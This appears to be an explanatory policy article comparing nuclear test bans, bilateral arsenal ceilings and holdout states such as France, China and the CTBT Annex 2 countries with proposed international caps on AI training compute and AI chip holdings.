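# Test bans, arsenal ceilings and holdout states: which limit on AI compute could many countries join?

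## What separates a ban on an event from a ceiling on a stock, and what is a holdout?

Most of the world's countries have joined treaties that ban nuclear test explosions, while treaties that cap long-range missiles and warheads have stayed almost entirely between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Researchers in AI policy now propose similar limits on the computing power that companies use to build advanced AI. Some proposals would forbid training any AI system above a set size, and some would limit how many AI chips a country, a company or a single building may hold. How many countries could join such a limit depends partly on what it restricts and partly on treaty law, which lets any state stay out.

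### Acts and stocks

An event ban is a treaty rule that forbids an act. A nuclear example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), it bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country that sets them off. The treaty lets a member own any number of warheads. A member breaks it only by exploding one in a forbidden place or by letting somebody else do so on territory it controls. The duty to stop others matters for AI because companies, rather than governments, carry out most of the large training.

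An inventory ceiling limits how much of something a state may hold. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those on long-range missiles and bombers ready for use. A country that exceeded this limit would have violated the treaty even if it never launched a warhead.

One proposal for AI includes both an event ban and a stock ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. The event ban applies to training, the process in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside an AI model until it performs well. The size of a training run is measured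 in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one with 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on any single run that uses more than a set number of FLOP is called a training-run cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would have exceeded this cap, since Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

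The draft also restricts AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022, and a chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, outside facilities that inspectors monitor. This is one kind of chip ceiling, which is any limit on the AI chips that a state, company or site may hold, or that factories may produce.

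The chip rule makes the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP hard to cross in secret, but it does much less to protect the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and real runs often reach around 40 percent of that. At this rate, one chip would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 16 would need five years, and a thousand chips would need about a month. The 16-chip cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days.

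A ban on an AI event would have to be monitored differently from a ban on nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth, and the network that monitors the 1996 test ban has 307 certified facilities to detect the shock and other traces, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) by the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's operation. A training run sends no comparable signal across borders, so Scher and colleagues would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and watch how their owners use them. Their ban on an act therefore depends on counting a stock, which the nuclear test bans never required.

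### Two members or many

Whether a treaty limits an event or a stock is separate from whether it has two members (bilateral) or more (multilateral). The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the famous test bans are multilateral and the famous arsenal ceilings are bilateral, but there are exceptions in both directions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1974, prohibits underground tests above 150 kilotons. It is an event ban with two members, and like a training-run cap it applies only above a set size. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, limits a stock by forbidding its members to have any nuclear weapons. It had 75 members by July 2026, none of them nuclear-armed, according to the IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments.

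The 2017 treaty sets the same ceiling, zero, for everyone. It is a uniform rule, which places the same obligation on every member, such as "no tests" or "none above this size". An allotted limit gives each member its own number, which the members have to bargain over. This difference may explain more about membership than the difference between events and stocks does.

A ban on an event can easily be the same rule for every country, from Tonga to the United States. A ceiling above zero is harder to make uniform. If a treaty allowed every nuclear-armed state 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States and Russia would have to stay at about their current levels, while the others could multiply their arsenals. A figure low enough to restrain the smaller arsenals would require the two largest powers to give up most of theirs. A ceiling that restrains everybody therefore usually needs a separate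 number for each member, and every member cares about the others' numbers as well as its own. Each pair of members has a balance to settle, so two members have one balance, three have three, and five have ten. Even one balance can be awkward to settle. The 1972 agreement on missile launchers, for example, allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44.

Bans on events tend to set one rule for everyone, and ceilings tend to allot a limit to each state, but there can be exceptions. A chip ceiling can be uniform if it applies to sites instead of states. The 16-chip limit, for example, would be the same for a warehouse in Texas and one in Shenzhen. A uniform rule can still burden countries unequally. A test ban is almost no burden to a country without a nuclear programme, a small one to a country that has finished its tests, and a heavy one to a country that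 is about to begin them. Uniformity leaves negotiators at most one number to argue about, such as 150 kilotons or 10²⁴ FLOP, but they can still disagree bitterly over who gives up more. The form of the rule may also not explain why nuclear ceilings had two members, since only two countries ever had strategic arsenals in the thousands.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the outside state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. However many countries join a test ban or a chip ceiling, they cannot impose it on a country that does not consent. The convention does leave open a slower route, since a treaty rule can bind outside states once it becomes international custom.

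A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. It first signs the text, which shows that it is willing to continue the process. If the treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not bind the state, which binds itself later by ratifying. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

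Accession is how a state that has not signed a treaty binds itself to it. It has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but a state can accede only if the treaty allows it or all the members agree, so a treaty's founders can keep others out. On 7 July 2026, Tonga signed and ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement that bans all nuclear explosions, and acceded to the 2017 prohibition treaty.

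A ratified treaty may not bind anyone yet, because it becomes legally binding on its members only at its entry into force. The treaty can set its own conditions for this. If it sets none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires every state that negotiated it to join first. Drafters of large treaties usually prefer a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty binds nobody until a given number, share or list of states has joined. The 1963 treaty needed only its three founders, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and took effect about two months after they signed. The 1996 treaty needs all 44 countries named in its second annex, the Annex 2 states. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists nine that have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

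Some treaties soften such a condition with a waiver, which lets the states that have ratified bring the treaty into force without a required state. The 1996 treaty has no waiver, but it allows the ratifying states to hold conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications, and they have done so since 1999.

### Three ways to be outside

A holdout is a state whose participation others want or need but which does not sign, or signs and does not ratify. Absence alone does not make a state a holdout. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, lists Nepal as having signed in October 1996 but never ratified. Nepal is not an Annex 2 state, so the treaty can enter into force without its ratification.

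India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the 1996 treaty, so they have no obligations under it, not even the interim restraint that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places on signatories.

The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it. The US government wanted to ratify, but the Senate refused by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports, so it now belongs to the same group. A signatory that will not ratify blocks entry into force as much as a country that never signed. Only the signatory has the interim duty, but this gives little protection because a signatory can end it by announcing that it will not join. Late in 2025, the United States and Russia both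 threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

Some states have refused nothing because nobody asked them to join. They count as holdouts only because the members' bargain depends on what they do with their weapons. Britain and France were in this position in 1972, when they took no part in the US-Soviet talks on missile launchers. The Soviet side declared that if America's NATO allies added missile submarines beyond those they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would be entitled to a matching increase. The Americans rejected the claim.

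China was once an outsider of this kind, but now it declines to join. In their report on the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note that China has long resisted American efforts to bring it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China's absence also affects what those two countries can agree on. The Moscow daily Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reports that Russia offered to keep New START's main limits for a time after the treaty ended, but Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China.

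### The main treaties in December 2026

No nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia has been in effect since New START expired in February (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The 1963 test ban has no end date, and the table gives its number of members in 2017.

| Treaty | What it limits | Members | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
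| 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | 125 | In force since October 1963 |
| 1972 SALT I accords (Interim Agreement and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty) | Launchers for long-range missiles; missile defences | United States and Soviet Union | Interim Agreement expired in 1977; missile-defence treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
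| 1991 START I | 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | United States and Soviet Union; after the Soviet collapse Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took the Soviet place | Expired in December 2009 |
| 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | 188 signatories, of which 179 have ratified | Not in force; nine of the 44 required ratifications missing |
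| 2010 New START | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 |

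## How did the 1963 test ban gather over a hundred states without France and China?

American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in ten days in July 1963. By 10 October, when it entered into force, 105 other governments had signed it (Schwelb, 1964, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*). Only ten of the 111 members of the United Nations had not, including France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960. The People's Republic of China, which then had no seat at the United Nations, also refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964.

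### What a new member had to accept

Article I bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water on a member's own territory, and forbids members to cause, encourage or take part in them anywhere else, according to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. A member could therefore remain an ally of France but could not help it test in the open air. The ban also covers peaceful explosions, such as those engineers hoped to use for digging harbours, because nobody could tell them from weapon tests without additional controls.

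Article III lets any state join, but the treaty needed only its founders' ratifications to enter into force, so no other country could delay it. Pakistan signed in August 1963 but did not ratify until 1988, and Argentina did not ratify until 1986. Neither delay affected the other members.

New members also did not have to admit inspectors. Disagreement over inspections had blocked a treaty for years. A distant earthquake can look like an underground explosion, so inspectors might have to visit the site to tell which it was. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side believed that it could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own equipment, so the treaty did not need inspectors.

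The three founders did keep a veto over amendments. Any member can propose an amendment, and a third of the members can force a conference on it, but it passes only with a majority that includes all three founders. In 1988, Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed extending the ban to underground explosions. They gathered enough support for a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States made clear it would block the change.

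### Three places to sign

A depositary is the government or organisation that receives a treaty's signatures and ratifications and keeps the official record. The 1963 treaty has three, in Washington, London and Moscow, and a state can deal with any of them. This made it easier to include governments that one side in the Cold War did not recognise. The United States recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan as the government of China, while the Soviet Union recognised the one in Beijing. The Soviet Union also recognised East Germany, which the United States and Britain did not.

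The dispute over Taiwan nearly delayed the treaty. W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, wrote a letter proposing how unrecognised governments could join, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied with one rejecting Chiang Kai-shek's participation. In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman reported telling Gromyko that such a letter would make his position in the Senate impossible because Chiang had strong American support. Both men withdrew their letters. Gromyko explained that Moscow had no diplomatic relations with Spain's government but accepted that it existed, whereas it did not recognise Chiang's government "even as existing".

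Gromyko then offered an unwritten understanding. Moscow would refuse Chiang's ratification, Washington could accept it, and the Soviet government would not comment publicly on the American decision. The United States could do the same with governments it did not recognise. Harriman told Gromyko that Washington wanted as many members as possible and was prepared to overlook many things it disliked.

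By Schwelb's count, 80 of the 105 signatories signed in all three capitals. Taiwan was among thirteen that signed only in Washington, and East Germany signed only in Moscow. When the Soviet government sent London a list that included East Germany, Britain refused to accept that entry, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). West Germany also signed, but its government stated that this did not imply recognition of East Germany.

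The British lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, whom Schwelb cites, thought this inconsistent, because a depositary that refuses to treat a government as a state can hardly claim that the treaty places obligations on that government. The objection is sound in law, but it had little practical effect, because the treaty did not depend on an agreed list of members. It set no quotas, and a disputed signature could neither bring it into force nor stop it from entering into force. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, did point out to the other two that a disputed member might cause trouble in a vote on an amendment. The understanding outlasted Washington's switch of recognition to Beijing in 1979. The American records that UNODA reproduces still describe Taiwan as bound by the treaty, and the authorities there say that they will comply.

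Perhaps because of these disputed entries, published membership figures differ. The US Department of State's list, whose latest entry dates from November 1991, has 117 members, made up of 94 ratifications and 23 accessions or successions. A succession is a new state's decision to keep a treaty that its former ruler had joined. The list does not count Byelorussia and Ukraine, because Washington regarded the Soviet ratification as covering them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's 2017 figure of 125 is plausible, since several new states have joined since 1991. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* gives 185, far above every other count and probably a mistake.

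### Why so many signed

The French president, Charles de Gaulle, mocked the long list of signatories. In a remark that appears in Time's *France*, he said that many states had agreed because they had no means of testing, and that asking them to was a little like asking someone not to swim across the Channel. Most of them did lack the means to test, and the treaty didn't require them to admit inspectors or hand over weapons.

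They also had a strong interest in the treaty's success. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust, called fallout, over great distances. In 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as its designers predicted, and the fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that collects in bones and teeth, was found in children far from any test site. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, the United Nations committee that tracks radiation exposure, UNSCEAR (2000), reports that the average concentration of strontium-90 in the air of the northern hemisphere fell about 97 percent, from 2.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre in 1963 to 0.075 in 1967.

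This improvement came about because the three founders stopped testing in the open air, so Ghana or Denmark would have had the same cleaner air without signing. The fallout explains why these countries wanted a treaty, but their own signatures did very little to reduce it, so they must have had other reasons to join. Time's *Cold War* suggested that most were using the treaty for their own political ends. Israel, which was working on a bomb, wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt, and East Germany wanted to look like a sovereign state. Signing required so little of these countries that such motives could be enough.

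The founders had political reasons for wanting many states to join. In a telegram quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Harriman was still piecing together a theory that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hoped to make China the only country to refuse, on an issue that poorer nations felt strongly about. Some Americans had similar hopes. Senator John Pastore thought the treaty might create a "moral inhibition" against a Chinese bomb, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record*.

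De Gaulle's joke did not fit every signatory. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the members that might have built nuclear weapons. These countries gave up some kinds of nuclear test but kept the right to test underground.

### What France and China objected to

France's objection predated the treaty. The Western powers had originally insisted that a test ban come with other disarmament measures. The United States and Britain dropped this condition in January 1959, but France kept it. The French government said it would go ahead with its tests until the nuclear powers agreed to end weapons production, convert their existing stocks to other uses and ban the possession and use of nuclear weapons.

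De Gaulle repeated the argument at a press conference on 29 July 1963, four days after the negotiators had initialled the text. According to Time, he said the treaty would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, and was so harmless that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said France would continue to equip itself with "the means of immeasurable destruction possessed by the other powers", because without them it would no longer control its own security and independence. He proposed a four-power conference on practical disarmament measures, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons.

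China responded two days later, on 31 July, with a statement calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (quoted in Taiwan Today). It proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons. As first steps, they would close military bases abroad, set up nuclear-free zones in four regions, stop trade in nuclear weapons and their designs, and end all tests, including underground ones. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to the world's heads of government on 2 August, in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). After its first test in October 1964, the Chinese government added in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) that the treaty's founders had tried "to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the three nuclear powers".

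France and China both objected that the ban favoured countries that had already done their testing. India made a related argument against the 1996 test ban treaty.

France and China probably didn't expect their disarmament plans to succeed, and each wanted its own bomb. But they were right that the treaty was unequal. Its founders had already carried out hundreds of tests in the open air and could continue underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American tests and 715 Soviet ones. UNSCEAR counts 197 American and 219 Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which implies that about four-fifths of the American tests and more than two-thirds of the Soviet ones took place underground. France could also continue underground, as it had been testing that way in the Sahara since November 1961. China would have had to learn how, and it first tested underground in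 1969.

### What Washington tried

The first Soviet draft named France as an original party. Khrushchev agreed on 15 July to remove France, after Harriman accepted that it ought to join later. Under the final text, the treaty could take effect only after all the original parties had ratified it, so including France among them would have given de Gaulle a veto.

President Kennedy then tried to persuade de Gaulle to put off his decision. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle* acknowledged that France would lose a source of information about nuclear weapons if it signed. It said the United States would be willing "to explore alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary", meaning that Washington might share what it had learned from its own tests. The American ambassador in Paris had asked for more exact wording, but Kennedy and his advisers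 chose to keep the offer vague, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. Time reported that the Americans expected France to accept some shared form of nuclear deterrent in return, and that de Gaulle did not want to owe the United States anything. The letter reached Paris on 25 July, and de Gaulle publicly refused on the 29th.

The United States sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In a January 1963 letter to Kennedy, published by the National Security Archive, Harriman suggested that cooperation with the Soviet Union might "compel China to stop nuclear development". When Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev in July, Khrushchev would not even admit that the Chinese programme worried him, according to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). Burr and Richelson (2000),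 in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that Khrushchev rebuffed American approaches about joint action and that US officials then explored military action without him.

The treaty's withdrawal clause was a milder precaution. The United States insisted on one because it needed the Senate's consent, and Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Gromyko seemed ready to accept it if the Americans dropped their proposed exception for peaceful explosions. The two sides then argued over the grounds for withdrawal. Washington wanted the clause to refer to a nuclear explosion in one of the forbidden environments, but Gromyko thought this amounted to accusing a future violator. Harriman answered that the explosion might come from "anyone outside the three", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Hailsham remarked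 that Moscow had a French problem and that the United States was worried about another power, evidently China.

Gromyko wanted broader words that would cover such explosions without mentioning them, and the final text comes close to this. It lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. Before the signing, Kennedy's advisers agreed on how the United States would use this clause. It would not leave just because China announced that it would not sign, but it would reconsider if China seemed about to test. China tested in October 1964, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

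The two superpowers also protected each other from embarrassment over their holdouts. Kennedy asked Moscow to say nothing if de Gaulle refused to sign. Harriman was to warn that if the Soviet government commented on France, Washington would have to make a similar statement about China.

### How much the refusals cost

UNSCEAR has compiled the yields of all atmospheric tests in megatons. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT. The years in the table come from the *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations* in Johnston's Archive.

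| Country | Atmospheric tests | Total yield (megatons) | Share of world total | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 219 | 247.3 | 56% | 1949–1962 |
| United States | 197 | 153.8 | 35% | 1945–1962 |
| Britain | 21 | 8.1 | 2% | 1952–1958 |
| China | 22 | 20.7 | 5% | 1964–1980 |
| France | 45 | 10.2 | 2% | 1960–1974 |

By the time the three founders signed the treaty, they had produced 409 of the 440 megatons ever exploded in the atmosphere, or 93 percent. France's four atmospheric tests before the treaty totaled less than a tenth of a megaton. After it, France and China added about 31 megatons, or 7 percent of the total. Their share of the strontium-90 was somewhat larger, because strontium-90 comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and the largest Soviet bombs drew most of their energy from fusion. France and China added about 10 percent of the total fission energy.

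In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, which released more energy than all of France and China's atmospheric tests after the treaty combined. The founders' tests in 1962, the last full year before the treaty, totaled 170 megatons. Nobody knows how long they would have kept up this pace without a treaty, but one more year of it would have outweighed the French and Chinese refusals, releasing over five times as much explosive energy as the two holdouts ever did.

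World totals don't show who received the fallout. France moved its tests from the Sahara to the South Pacific in 1966. Southern air had always carried less strontium-90 than northern air, and the southern average fell from a peak of 0.18 millibecquerels per cubic metre in 1964 to 0.046 by 1968. In 1969, after France's first hydrogen bomb tests, it rose to 0.089, about half the peak. In the north, the yearly average after 1967 never exceeded 6 percent of its 1963 level. France's refusal therefore removed a larger share of the treaty's benefit in the southern hemisphere than in the northern.

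### How the two holdouts stopped

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973. France had never joined the test ban treaty, so they argued that fallout on their territory and on the high seas violated their rights under general international law. In June the court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear and carried out more tests in 1973 and 1974.

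During 1974, however, the French president and other officials announced that France would test only underground after that summer's series. In December the court decided, by nine votes to six, that these declarations legally bound France and that the two cases so no longer had a purpose. It did not rule on whether atmospheric tests were unlawful. France had taken on an obligation much like the treaty's without joining the treaty, and it later tested underground.

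Nobody brought a similar case against China. It carried out its last atmospheric test in October 1980, and Premier Zhao Ziyang announced in March 1986 that it would conduct no more atmospheric tests. By then China had been testing underground for more than 16 years.

Outside pressure was probably not the main reason either country stopped testing in the atmosphere. France ignored the interim order and completed its planned tests. Both countries had mastered the hydrogen bomb and learned to test underground before they gave up atmospheric tests. Protests from the Pacific and the example of more than a hundred treaty members probably made those tests more politically damaging, but France and China stopped only when they could do without them militarily.

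### Did underground tests make the refusals bearable?

One explanation for the treaty's survival without France and China is that fallout is cumulative. Each test adds to the total, but no French or Chinese test could bring back the 170 megatons a year that the founders had stopped exploding. Other harms are all-or-nothing, so one outsider can spoil the whole result. The test yields support this explanation for the harm to health. But the American officials who worried about China in 1963 feared a Chinese weapon, and fallout had little to do with that fear.

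The right to test underground helps to explain why the founders could accept the military risk. In an earlier informal halt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped all tests from late 1958, including underground tests, but France did not take part. France carried out three tests in 1960 and a fourth in April 1961. In May the Soviet government warned that it might have to test if France continued. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, although France had not tested again, and the United States followed two weeks later.

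The French tests had produced almost no fallout by the standards of the time, so the Soviet complaint cannot have been about health. It may have been a pretext, since the Soviet Union was ready within two months to explode the largest bomb ever built. The informal halt was also weaker than a treaty in other ways, but it gave the Soviet Union no permitted way to keep up with a rival's ally that was still testing. After 1963 each founder could keep up by testing underground. One of the American military chiefs' conditions for supporting the treaty in the Senate was that a vigorous programme of underground tests would continue.

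The founders' lead in nuclear weapons must also have mattered. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, when the United States had already carried out hundreds of tests and had thousands of weapons. If a holdout had been close to matching the United States, Washington might have used the treaty's withdrawal clause. But withdrawing over China would have freed the Soviet Union to test in the atmosphere again and done nothing to stop China.

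Some members immediately saw a drawback in allowing underground tests to continue. Iraq, one of the first countries to sign, told a United Nations committee that these tests would largely cancel the treaty's gains by stimulating the arms race and reviving the danger that nuclear weapons would spread. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out well over a thousand underground tests.

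## Why does the 1996 test ban need 44 named states to take effect?

The 1963 treaty needed three ratifications to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which extended the ban to underground explosions, needs 44 particular countries to ratify it, and any one of them can stop it from taking effect for the rest. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, which could adopt a text only if no member objected. Most members wanted a looser rule. But Russia, Britain and China insisted that the ban should bind nobody until it bound India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers, and hardly anyone would accept a treaty that named just those eight. The list of 44 included the eight without appearing to single them out.

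Rebecca Johnson monitored the talks for a group of non-governmental organisations and later reconstructed the bargaining in *Unfinished Business*, a 2009 history published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She supports the treaty but thinks the entry rule was a blunder.

### From 30 states to every state with a reactor

Sweden's 1993 draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Australia led the delegations that preferred to set a number without naming states, so that no single government could hold up the treaty. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. Japan thought 30 would be enough, because pressure from neighbours and other governments could bring in the rest later.

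The British ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that requiring only a set number of ratifications gave "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered. Britain and France wanted every member of the conference to ratify. India and Pakistan were already members, and the British and French governments expected the conference to admit Israel soon. Russia proposed 65 ratifications, including those of all states that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) identified as having nuclear reactors or research programmes. China wanted to require ratification by both the conference members and the states the IAEA identified.

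The United States regarded ratification by the five nuclear powers as the minimum and worried that a long list of required states would delay the treaty. It suggested two ways to soften such a list. The treaty could take effect when 95 percent of the listed states had ratified. Or, if it was still not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference and waive the missing ratifications, provided that all five nuclear powers had ratified. Mexico called this condition "multi-hostage taking" because each of the five would keep a veto. China complained that it discriminated against the five.

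Australia also proposed letting each state waive the conditions for entry into force for itself, an idea borrowed from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A country that ratified that treaty could use the waiver to be bound at once, while more cautious neighbours waited. This worked in Latin America because each member arranged its own inspections with the IAEA. The test ban was to rely on a worldwide network of monitoring stations and a shared inspectorate, and other delegations doubted that a few early members could set these up.

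Austria's answer, first proposed in June 1995, was provisional application, an agreement to carry out a treaty before it is legally in force. Under the proposal, the states that had ratified could meet two years after the first ratification and decide to apply all or part of the treaty among themselves, including the monitoring system and its budget. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack full legal force, so inspectors could not visit a suspected test site unless the suspected state cooperated. Other delegations asked whether a state that had ratified but voted against provisional application would have to go along with it.

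The table sets these proposals against the 179 ratifications that the CTBTO counted in July 2026.

| Proposed condition | Sponsor | Met by July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 or any 60 states | Japan (30); Australia and Indonesia (60) | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No; China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| Every member of the conference | Britain and France, at first | No |
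| 65 states, including all with reactors or nuclear research programmes | Russia | No |
| Every conference member and every state with reactors | China | No |
| 95 percent of a list | United States | No |
| A waiver conference, once the five nuclear powers have ratified | United States | No |
| 65 of the 68 states on an IAEA list | Iran | No; nine are missing |
| Each ratifying state may waive the conditions for itself | Australia | Yes, for any state that chose to |
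| Ratifying states may apply the treaty provisionally | Austria | Yes, if they so decided |

By this measure, several of the compromises would have failed too. Only a simple number of ratifications, or a waiver that did not depend on the nuclear powers, would have brought the treaty into force. Japan's threshold would have been met early, since 51 countries had ratified by October 1999, according to the US government's International Information Programs. But the comparison is imperfect, because some governments may have found it easy to ratify a treaty that would not bind them until the nuclear powers had joined.

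### Why the nuclear powers wanted India, Pakistan and Israel

The demand rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Most countries had already renounced nuclear weapons by joining, but India, Pakistan and Israel never had. For the nuclear powers, a test ban was therefore useful mainly for restraining those three.

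Each government also had its own reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Egypt wanted to bind Israel, and Pakistan wanted to bind India. Russia had little to fear from an Indian bomb, but may have thought China would stay out if India did. Weston explained that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan that the treaty could not bind it before India, so Pakistan would sign, and India would then join rather than stand alone. Pakistan did vote for the treaty at the United Nations, but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed. Diplomats took this to mean until India signed.

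Many people in Geneva thought these reasons were too weak to explain how hard Britain fought for the strict entry rule. The American moratorium of 1992 had also stopped British tests, which took place in Nevada, and some suspected that Britain was retaliating against the United States. A senior European diplomat called the rule "Britain's Revenge". That is gossip, but Johnson found that the British defence ministry was more attached to the rule than the foreign office was.

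It's also unclear whether any of the three powers would have abandoned the treaty over this point. China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, told Johnson that binding India, Pakistan and Israel was a very important aim, but he never called it a condition for signing, which is how he had described the rules on inspections. A former US official recalled a Russian memo suggesting that, if the conference missed its September deadline, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty themselves and then open it to others, as the founders of the 1963 test ban had done. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India. The United States didn't pursue the idea, and few negotiators in Geneva knew about it.

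### The list nobody would accept

In March 1996, Britain proposed openly singling out the states that the long lists were meant to include. It suggested requiring ratification from the states on the IAEA list that no treaty barred from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Those were the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel, so eight states would have had a veto instead of several dozen.

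The reaction was hostile, for reasons that had little to do with testing. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping India, Pakistan and Israel with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would seem to grant the three the same status and so weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt and other Arab governments rejected anything that appeared to legitimise an Israeli bomb. Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied having one, would accept being named in a list of forty states but not in a list of eight. India and China called the formula discriminatory. Some of the five also disliked sharing their special status.

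Pakistan put it into the draft, though Britain had never formally proposed it. Other delegations saw this as part of Pakistan's rivalry with India.

### Seismic stations as a test of commitment

The chair of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, issued his own draft treaty on 28 May 1996. It would take effect only after ratification by the 37 countries that were to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, which analyses samples for radioactive traces of an explosion. Britain had promoted the idea, arguing that a country willing to host part of the monitoring system had already shown some commitment to the treaty.

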